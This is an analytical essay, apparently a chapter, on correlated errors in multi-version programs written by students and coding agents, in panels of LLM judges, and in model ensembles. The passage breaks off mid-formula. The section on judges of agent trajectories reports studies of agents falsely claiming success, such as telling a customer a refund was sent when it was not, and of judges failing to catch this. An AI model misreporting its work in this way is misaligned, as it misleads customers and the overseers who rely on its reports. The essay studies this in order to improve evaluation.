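For a majority vote among three programs, 3θ² − 2θ³ replaces θ² in the average. For larger votes, the replacement is the binomial sum from Condorcet's theorem. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which an average program fails on 2 of every 10,000 inputs and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion takes five programs according to the independence formula, but 17 when the variation in difficulty is included.

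Adding programs can also make the vote less accurate. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong, as happened with extra runs on the misleading refund requests. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average if there is no input on which more than half of the possible programs fail.

### Making the methods differ

Their model assumes that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by different methods, for example in different languages or with different testing rules. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and another from method B, then

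P(both fail) = (mean θ_A)(mean θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose inputs come in two equally common types. Programs written by method A fail on 1.8% of the first type and 0.2% of the second, and for method B the rates are reversed. Every program therefore fails on 1% of inputs overall, and if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 100 inputs per million. Instead, two programs from the same method fail together on 164 inputs per million, and two from different methods on only 36.

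This makes it worthwhile to look for methods with different weaknesses, but we can't tell from the theory which methods those are. Programs written in two languages that look very different may still be likely to fail on the same inputs, in which case the covariance is as large as the variance was. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for dividing methods among three programs in a majority vote. The only way to find out which methods have different weaknesses is to write the programs and record where they fail, which used to be too expensive for most projects.

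### The same specification given to coding agents

Coding agents have made this much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used five harnesses (the software that lets a model edit files and run commands): Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. These ran 23 models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to small open models. Each combination of harness and model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

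The agents received the original specification, 15 examples and the function for comparing numbers at limited precision, but no hints about algorithms. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random cases. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output. All six Cursor programs passed, compared with eight of 15 from Gemini. Python had the highest pass rate (18 of 23) and Pascal the lowest (13 of 23).

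The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. At least two failed together on 429 of them, while independence predicts 115.36. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Ron and colleagues used the same test as Knight and Leveson. With K observed joint failures, μ expected ones and T inputs,

z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ/T)) = (429 − 115.36) / 10.74 = 29.20.

A test statistic above 2.58 would have been enough to reject, at the 99% level, the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

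The table compares the two experiments and gives failures per million inputs. The voting results that assume independent failures are calculated from the individual programs' failure rates. The 1986 result for actual votes is calculated from the published counts of joint failures.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
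| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures, vote of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean failures, vote of three, observed | 37 | 131 |

Ron and colleagues describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting removed two thirds of the failures. But if the programs failed independently, a group of three would average only 0.3 failures, and that average could not exceed 0.45 for any set of programs with the same mean failure rate. The observed average is about 300 times that upper limit.

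The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but this doesn't show that agents are more reliable than professional programmers. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

### One shared mistake and one bad program

Voting removed 95% of the students' failures but only 66% of the agents', even though the ratio of observed to expected joint failures was about ten for the students and less than four for the agents. The ratio is a misleading measure of how correlated the errors are because it counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or 20. In 1986, most joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so a random group of three seldom contained two programs that failed together.

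Ron and colleagues do not list every program's failures, but their published totals fit the following pattern exactly:

- Sixteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs and on no others.
- Another program failed on those 419 and on 550 more, while the worst program failed on the 419 and on 10,050 more.
- Two programs failed on the same ten inputs, and one failed alone on 435.
- The remaining 27 never failed.

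A group of three therefore loses the vote on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18 programs that fail there. There are C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 5,406 such groups. Another 46 groups contain both of the programs that share ten failures. Subtracting both numbers from the 17,296 possible groups leaves the 11,844 that never fail. The pattern also reproduces the average of 130.99 and the expected 115.36 joint failures.

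It also makes it possible to separate the failures that voting removed from those it didn't:

| Source of failures | Mean failures, one program | Mean failures, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| Other failures of the worst program | 209.4 | 0 |
| All other failures | 20.9 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting removed almost all the failures that occurred in only one program, but only 17% of those on the 419 inputs where more than one program failed. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 56% of all failures. If that program were excluded, one program would average 173 failures and a vote of three would average 123, a reduction of 29% instead of two thirds.

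This still has some value, because nobody knew in advance which program was bad. A program as unreliable as the worst one passes 200 random tests about 12% of the time, and voting protects against that. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. But a longer acceptance test would have helped more. A program that fails on 419 inputs per million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. The longer test needs known correct answers. Ron and colleagues had them from their reference program, but most projects lack them.

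#### Where the shared mistake came from

The 419 shared failures came from a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. Three of the 15 conditions require this check, and the mistake appeared in the two that use points spaced apart in the data. For example, if two points are four units apart and a third is half a unit above the midpoint between them, the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 contains them. If the limit is 3, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

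The circle mistake is better explained by difficulty than by weaknesses in the specification, to which Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors. Whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer, and 30 of the 48 programs got it right on all 419 inputs. A worked example with three points almost in a line might prevent this kind of mistake, but rewriting an ambiguous specification would not necessarily do so. Ron and colleagues' explanation fits a different mistake, in programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification leaves open which of two ways to measure an angle a program should use, and the two can give different results at limited precision.

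#### Different languages, different agents

Mixing languages hardly helped. Ron and colleagues calculated the error correlation, φ, for each pair of programs. Because φ is undefined if either program never fails, they had values for only 146 pairs of programs in different languages. In 81 of these, φ was exactly 1, meaning both programs failed on the same inputs. The counts imply that eight of the 17 Rust programs failed on the 419 shared inputs, as did five of the 18 Python programs and five of the 13 Pascal programs. A group with one program in each language would average 133 failures, slightly more than the average for a group chosen without regard to language. The same inputs were hard in all three languages, so the languages were not different methods in Littlewood and Miller's terms.

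The blog Shape of Code recalculated the results for each language and found 424 to 426 joint failures, compared with the 6 to 57 expected if failures were independent. The paper reports 419 observed and 3 to 24 expected. The blog post does not explain why its figures differ from the paper's, but the differences are small compared with the gap between observed and expected failures.

Using different harnesses made a small difference at most. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, φ was exactly 1 for 87 of the 158 pairs from different harnesses (55%) and 34 of the 52 from the same harness (65%). These figures exclude programs that never failed, including all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test. Each of those 11 did better alone than the average vote of three programs. As with Gemini and Devstral on software issues, one run of a stronger agent may be better value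 than several runs of mixed quality, if the buyer can tell which agent is stronger.

The experiment can't show whether the model or the harness made the difference, because each harness ran its own set of models. It also can't show whether mixing agents is better than running one agent repeatedly, because each combination of model and harness wrote only one program per language. Ron and colleagues also used a single specification, which has been public since 1986 along with discussions of its typical faults, so the models may have seen both during training.

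#### Stopping when the programs disagree

The systems on the A310 and the Gothenburg railway stopped or handed over control when their programs disagreed, instead of taking a majority vote. With three programs, a wrong output gets through under that rule only if all three give the same wrong output on the same input. In the 2026 experiment, this could happen only in the 816 groups of three drawn from the 18 programs that fail on the 419 shared inputs.

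The average number of wrong outputs that get through would then be at most 20 per million, compared with 131 for the majority vote and 387 for a single program. But the system would stop on about one input in 1,000, and someone or something would have to handle those inputs. Agreement also worked better as a filter than as a vote for Mehta's research agents, but they disagreed on more than a third of their tasks. The programs here almost always agree, so the filter has little downside where stopping is safe.

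## Nine judges from seven model families

Voting among programs works because a computer can compare their outputs exactly. Much of an agent's work produces no output that a computer can compare this way. Checking whether an agent's reply to a customer was accurate and complete requires reading it, and many teams use a language model as the judge. A panel of judges from different companies is like a set of programs written by different teams.

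*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, April 2024) argued for using panels of models as judges. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges and people each decided whether answers to three sets of factual questions contained the reference answer. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.763, and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time. It also reduced the bias that arises when a judge scores its own model's answers.

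### Measuring the shared errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors were in a larger panel of nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study is a May 2026 preprint by a single author at Apple.

The judges worked on three datasets about inference in everyday language. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges ran at temperature zero and answered with one word.

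Each judge then has an error vector, a list of 1,000 ones and zeros with a 1 wherever it differed from the human label. For two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation between their vectors is the phi coefficient:

φ = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)].

The calculation for two refund runs also works for judges with different error rates. On MNLI, Claude was wrong 31.7% of the time and Gemini 32.4%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10.3% of items. Their φ of 0.603 means that both were wrong on about 23.4%. When Gemini was wrong, Claude was also wrong about 72% of the time. The least correlated pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, had a φ of 0.161.

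The nine judges form 36 pairs, with a mean φ of 0.391. The effective number of votes is therefore n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The interval reflects only the choice of items, so another set of judges could fall outside it. n_eff was 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI.

Kohli checked the MNLI figure with a second estimate that does not average the pairs. Rescale every judge's errors to have variance 1, give each judge a weight so that the squared weights add up to 1, and choose the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible. The variance of that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the 9 × 9 table of correlations, λ_max. It would be 1 for independent judges and 9 for identical ones. Here it was 4.17, and

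n_eff = 9/λ_max = 9/4.17 = 2.16.

The eigenvalue estimate can never be higher than the first estimate. Equal weights give a variance of 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, which is the denominator of the first formula, and the largest eigenvalue is at least that large. The two estimates are close, which shows that the correlation is spread across the whole panel rather than coming from a small group of near-copies.

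Judges from the same company made only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different companies. The two OpenAI models had a φ of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered n_eff to 1.93, because the more accurate judges tended to fail on the same items.

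Extra judges therefore added very little. The average n_eff was 1.69 across all possible panels of three judges and 1.96 across panels of five. All nine judges reached 2.18, so going from five to nine added an average of 0.22 of a vote. With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would reach 2.56. The best panel of five reached 2.17, almost the same as all nine, at five ninths of the cost.

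### Simulated judges that err independently

n_eff does not give the accuracy of a vote, so Kohli estimated the accuracy lost to shared errors by simulating a panel whose members individually behave like the real judges but err independently.

For each judge, he recorded how often it gave each label when the correct one was "implies", "contradicts" or "leaves open". He did this separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, because judges make more errors on items people disagree on. For each item, the simulation then drew nine independent votes from the matching records and returned the most common label, repeating this 10,000 times.

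| Dataset | Simulated independent panel | Actual panel | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 7.6 |

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to shared difficulty, or 13.5% when he sorts the items into ten levels instead of three. But these levels measure how much people disagree, and an item that people find easy can still be hard for every model. Suppose that on one level all nine judges are right on the same two thirds of the items and wrong on the rest. With two possible labels, the simulation would predict 86% accuracy for the panel, while the real panel could not exceed 67%. The shortfall is a sound measure of the error from assuming independence, but it can't separate shared bias from items that are hard for all models, a problem that also arose with Knight and Leveson's students.

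Unanimous verdicts show the effect most clearly. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user who sees only the votes can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. Nine independent judges of that accuracy would be right 99.9% of the time when unanimous, by the formula for step voting with a lead of nine votes. The actual panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than the rest, since accuracy was only 63.1% on items where at least one judge dissented. But a team that accepted every unanimous verdict without review would be accepting a wrong one about one time in eleven.

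### The panel against its best member

On MNLI the panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as the 71.8% of its best member, Qwen3-32B. On the other two datasets the best member was clearly ahead. The 2024 study used a different baseline, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which was not a member, though they also listed the members' scores. Kohli incorrectly describes their baseline as the average judge. The table compares both studies on the same basis. Its last row comes from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

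| Task and measure | GPT-4 | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, kappa | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA, kappa | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, kappa | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| MNLI, accuracy | – | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI, accuracy | – | – | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI, accuracy | – | – | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench, accuracy | – | – | 95.5% | 92.7% |

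The panel scored higher than its average member wherever that average is available. In the 2024 study, the panel scored within 0.014 of its best member on all three question sets, and below it on one. Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the small judges being individually better at this task. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its score. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

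A panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which member is best. Qwen led on MNLI, but Claude led on SNLI and RewardBench. A team that picked Claude for its SNLI results would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. Verga and colleagues make the same argument, noting that no single judge was best in all their settings.

Votes alone are a poor way to identify the best judge. When errors are correlated, the judge that agrees most often with the others may just share the most common mistakes. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, refines the idea of trusting judges that agree with the others and uses it to estimate every judge's error rates without labels. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, below the plain vote.

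How reliably a team can choose between judges using labelled data depends on the number of items. If Qwen and Claude have the average correlation of 0.391, a team would need about 560 labelled items to rank them correctly 95% of the time. With 200, it would do so about 84% of the time. Calculating a panel's n_eff requires measuring φ, which also takes labels, so any team that can calculate n_eff can also rank its judges. In Kohli's data, the estimate of n_eff settled after 200 to 300 items.

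Kohli also tried to close the gap to the simulated panel with better ways of combining the votes. Among the methods that gave stable results, the best result came from Dawid–Skene, which closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. Weights that account for the correlations closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. He concludes that the correlated inputs are the bottleneck and that no weighting can fix this.

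His own results suggest this claim is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weighting votes by accuracy did little on MNLI because the judges' accuracies there were so similar that the best judge counted only 1.11 times as much as the worst. The percentages for the best judge are somewhat optimistic because Kohli picked that judge using the same items he scored it on, but a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is too large to come from that alone.

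Dropping a judge can also make the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), and removing any one of five other judges raised it slightly.

### Ambiguous questions and human labellers

These datasets come from ChaosNLI, a collection for studying human disagreement, and people often disagree about the labels. On MNLI, at least 80% of people chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 items. A judge's "error" is therefore often an answer that a large minority of people also gave. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. But 36 of these came from the third of items that divided people most, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

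Ambiguity lowers n_eff even for people. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, treated them as a panel's votes, and found an n_eff of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. As with repeated samples from one model, the correlation comes entirely from differences between items. For nine labels, n_eff would be about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. These values are a fairer baseline for the nine judges than nine independent votes. The judges reached roughly 40% to 64% of the human values, compared with 24% to 28% of nine.

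Ambiguity does not fully explain the correlation. On the 179 items where people largely agreed, n_eff rose only to 2.67. The judges also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions, which accounted for about half of the cases where all nine were wrong, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, n_eff was 1.99, but some of that correlation arose because all nine judges tended to prefer whichever response came first.

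On MNLI, n_eff barely changed with a reworded prompt (2.17), labels in reverse order (2.15) or a temperature of 0.5 (2.17). Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered n_eff to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Varying the prompt is therefore unlikely to make the judges' opinions much more independent.

### Repeats with newer judges

Two groups also measured n_eff in September 2026. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used Kohli's three datasets, sampling method and prompt with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They found n_eff values of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, which imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. Kohli's correlations were lower, at 0.33 to 0.39, so the 32 judges were worth no more than Kohli's nine. The group published the judges' votes, so others can recompute the figures. On a fourth dataset, online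 comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 had an n_eff of 1.68.

They also measured how closely the panel's vote shares match the shares of people who gave each label, which suits ambiguous items better. A random sample of human labels gets closer to the full human distribution as the sample grows. On the three language datasets, the 32 judges came as close as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels would. The same panels scored 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the judges' deviations were, regardless of how large the deviations were. Saying that a panel is worth a certain number of votes therefore means little without specifying what the votes are for.

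Li and colleagues then searched for better panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges, replaced up to two, and kept the most accurate combination, which raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Judges ranked 11th or lower replaced some of the top seven because the top judges duplicated one another's errors. The gains are probably overstated, since Li and colleagues compared thousands of panels on the same 1,000 items they used to measure the gains.

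In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) moved from language inference to a task in which judges chose the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 RewardBench pairs, with tied votes counted as wrong.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Mean correlation | n_eff | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
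| Small open models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest n_eff was the most accurate. Kohli estimates that halving his judges' mean φ to 0.20 would raise n_eff to 3.5 and close about half of the shortfall, assuming the judges stay as accurate as they are. The small open models already have a correlation of about 0.20, but their vote is far less accurate than that of three strong judges that share most of their errors. On 300 pairs about response safety, the three strong judges averaged 71% individually, but their vote was right on 68%.

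n_eff is useful for judging whether one system is better than another. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs, the 1,000 votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs and compared a test that treats every vote as independent with one that counts each pair once. In 28% of the sets from one RewardBench category, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not. A team that treats the votes as independent may therefore report an improvement that its data doesn't support.

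A panel can outscore all of its members even when n_eff is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels for 12,726 synthetic product listings, at a total cost of $290.50. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 model-prompt combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outscored every one of them. The comparison favours the panel, however, because on the 89% of listings where the panel agreed with the label under test, the team accepted that label as correct without human review, and any judge that dissented counted as wrong. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%. Unanimity was a safer sign of correctness here than with Kohli's sentences, probably because the listings were much less ambiguous.

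By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on tasks where judges score work against written criteria, the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. As in Kohli's study, the researchers identified the best judge on the same pairs they used for the comparison, which favours that judge. In some comparisons, the best judge was a specialized scoring model that was not one of the three.

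### Judges of agent trajectories

The judges in these studies read only a few sentences or a pair of responses, while a judge of an agent may have to read dozens of steps. Nobody seems to have measured n_eff for judges from several families on that longer task, though some evidence suggests that they share errors on it too.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests whether five judge models can detect false success, in which an agent reports that it has done a task when it hasn't, in simulated customer-service conversations. Given one false success and one real one, even the best combination of judge and prompt rated the false one as more suspicious less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying the full task specification did not help. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B all treated confident closing words as a sign of success, whatever had happened.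 If a refund agent writes "your money is on its way" without having issued the payment, three such judges could easily all approve it.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a similar failure when the votes are repeated samples from one judge. Taking three samples per trajectory increased the running time from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 trajectories in which the agent's final reply made a claim that its records did not support, and in 32 of these, none of the three samples flagged a problem. A mixed panel might do better, since this experiment used only one model at a time.

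Judges' shared errors can also change when the agent changes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026, a different Li from the 32-judge study) had three judges assess patches for 250 software issues. In a follow-up with eight versions of a coding agent, the judges accepted more of the failed patches as the agents became more capable, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Better agents seem to write more convincing wrong patches, so an n_eff measured on one agent's work may not hold after the agent is upgraded.

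*AgentRewardBench* (2025) already has the expert labels and verdicts from several judges needed to fill in an outcome matrix for web-agent trajectories. A shop could build its own matrix by having people label 200 to 300 refund trajectories and running each candidate judge on all of them. It could then use the labels to find the best judge, check whether a panel beats it, and measure how often a unanimous panel is wrong.

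## Sixty-seven models and the tasks they all fail

Mixing models from many companies, as agents or as judges, helps only if the models fail on different tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences among more than 350 models. They used answers from two public leaderboards: 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's HELM. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

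When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across pairs, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added 5.0 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. Using models from different companies therefore removes only part of the overlap in errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions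 they both missed.

In their ICML paper, Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all questions and all wrong answers alike. Strong models mostly miss hard questions, and some of those may have one especially tempting wrong option, so part of the extra agreement could come from the questions rather than from the models becoming more alike.

The measure shows how concentrated wrong answers are, which matters for a plurality vote, but not how often every model in a pool is wrong at once. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closer to measuring that. Each of 20 firms ranks the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% got none, although some of them may not have suited any of the jobs.

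### A ceiling on routers, votes and cascades

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a June preprint, measures joint failure directly. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of tasks on which every model in a pool is wrong. Chen uses it to bound what votes, routers and cascades can achieve. A router picks one model for each task before any of them answers. A cascade of models, unlike Han's cascade of gates, starts with a cheap model and passes the task to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

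All three return an answer that one of the models gave. On a task where every model is wrong, that answer must be wrong too. Such tasks make up a share β of the total, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

A perfect selector, which returns a right answer whenever there is one, reaches this limit. If the best single model has accuracy a, the most that any selection can add is

(1 − β) − a = (share of tasks the best model gets wrong) − β.

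On 330 problems from MATH-500, the best of Chen's 67 models was right 83.6% of the time, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. Selecting among the models' answers could therefore add at most 11.2 points over the best model. Even when β is low, selection may add little, because the best model may already be close to the ceiling.

The ceiling 1 − β is a form of coverage, with one attempt from each of many models instead of many attempts from one, so it depends on the number of attempts as well as the models. The smaller Llama-3 model in Brown and colleagues' logs solved 98.4% of its MATH problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. That is a higher share than Chen's 67 models solved with one attempt each, though on a different selection of problems. The bound also doesn't apply when another model reads all the answers and writes a new one, since the new answer can be right when all the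 others are wrong. Chen's subtitle includes such systems, but the proof covers them only when they return one of the original answers.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot determine β

Teams that measure diversity usually report ρ, the average error correlation between pairs of models. With three or more models, pools with the same pairwise correlations can have different values of β. Chen's example compares two pools of three models, in which each model is wrong half the time. The number of wrong models is always even in one pool and always odd in the other.

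| Share of tasks | Always even | Always odd |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three wrong (β) | 0% | 25% |
| Error correlation of every pair | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling, 1 − β | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 25% | 75% |

A four-task example shows why this works. In the even pool, all three models get one task right, and a different pair gets each of the other three wrong. In the odd pool, all three models get one task wrong, and a different single model gets each of the others wrong. In both pools, each model makes two errors, and each pair is wrong together on one task in four. For models that are wrong half the time, this is the rate expected if their errors were independent, so ρ is zero and the effective number of votes is three in both pools.

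The last two rows, calculated from the shares above them, rank the pools in opposite orders. The even pool has a perfect ceiling, but its vote is right only a quarter of the time. The odd pool has a lower ceiling, which its vote reaches. Voting was also more accurate for Kaniovski's three voters when they failed on the same questions. β limits how accurate a perfect selector can be, but a team that plans to vote still has to measure the accuracy of the vote itself.

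### How often every model fails

Chen's 67 models come from 21 providers and range from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. For some of the tasks, Chen ran a smaller pool. The outcome matrices are public, so others can recompute the results.

| Tasks | Models | Tasks graded | All wrong | β (95% interval) | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
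| MATH, hardest level | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3) | – | 95.6% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) | – | 87.3% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3) | 84.6% | 100% |

The models solved 45% of the programming problems on average. All 18 failed together on about one problem in 13. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on at most about one problem in 47,000. But each β is estimated from between zero and 17 shared failures, so the intervals are wide.

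Benchmark errors can also cause shared failures. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and found 160 questions that all of them missed. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Chen kept only programming problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, so the 7.9% is less likely to come from broken tests.

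The free-response science figure depends heavily on the grading. Five language models graded each answer by majority vote. β would have been 24.1% if a correct mark had required all five to approve, and 3.8% if one approval had been enough. The judges may also share errors, as Kohli's did. Chen left out 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model gave no complete answer. Those questions were harder, so the true rate may be higher.

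These science questions are the same in both formats, so Chen can separate the effect of format from the effect of subject. Among the models that answered both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Chen concludes that co-failure depends on whether a task is open-ended, whatever its subject. Guessing accounts for at least part of the difference. Eighteen models choosing at random among four options would all miss a question only 0.6% of the time, so a multiple-choice test can have a β near zero even if no model knows the answers. The free-response figure is the better guide for agents, because their tasks rarely come with options.

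Chen excluded reasoning-only model variants because their long outputs complicated grading. Those variants are usually strongest at mathematics, so the MATH figures probably overstate how often the best available systems would all fail together.

### The calibration trap

Could a team have predicted β from pairwise correlations after all, with some extra assumptions? Chen tried a standard statistical model called a single-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each task a shared difficulty Z and each language model its own random noise e, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model gets the task wrong when

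√r × Z + √(1 − r) × e > t,

where r sets how much of the outcome comes from shared difficulty, and t makes the overall error rate match the data. For a given difficulty the models err independently, so the chance that all m of them fail is the chance that one fails, raised to the power m. Averaging this over all difficulties gives the predicted β.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula to explain why adding correlated models can stop reducing the error rate. For example, if each model is wrong 25% of the time and r = 0.78, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 22% of the time.

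The trap is to put ρ in place of r. The correlation r is between hidden scores on a continuous scale, and statisticians call it tetrachoric. ρ is the correlation between records of right and wrong, which is smaller because reducing a score to two categories discards information. For two models that are each wrong half the time,

ρ = (2/π) × arcsin(r),

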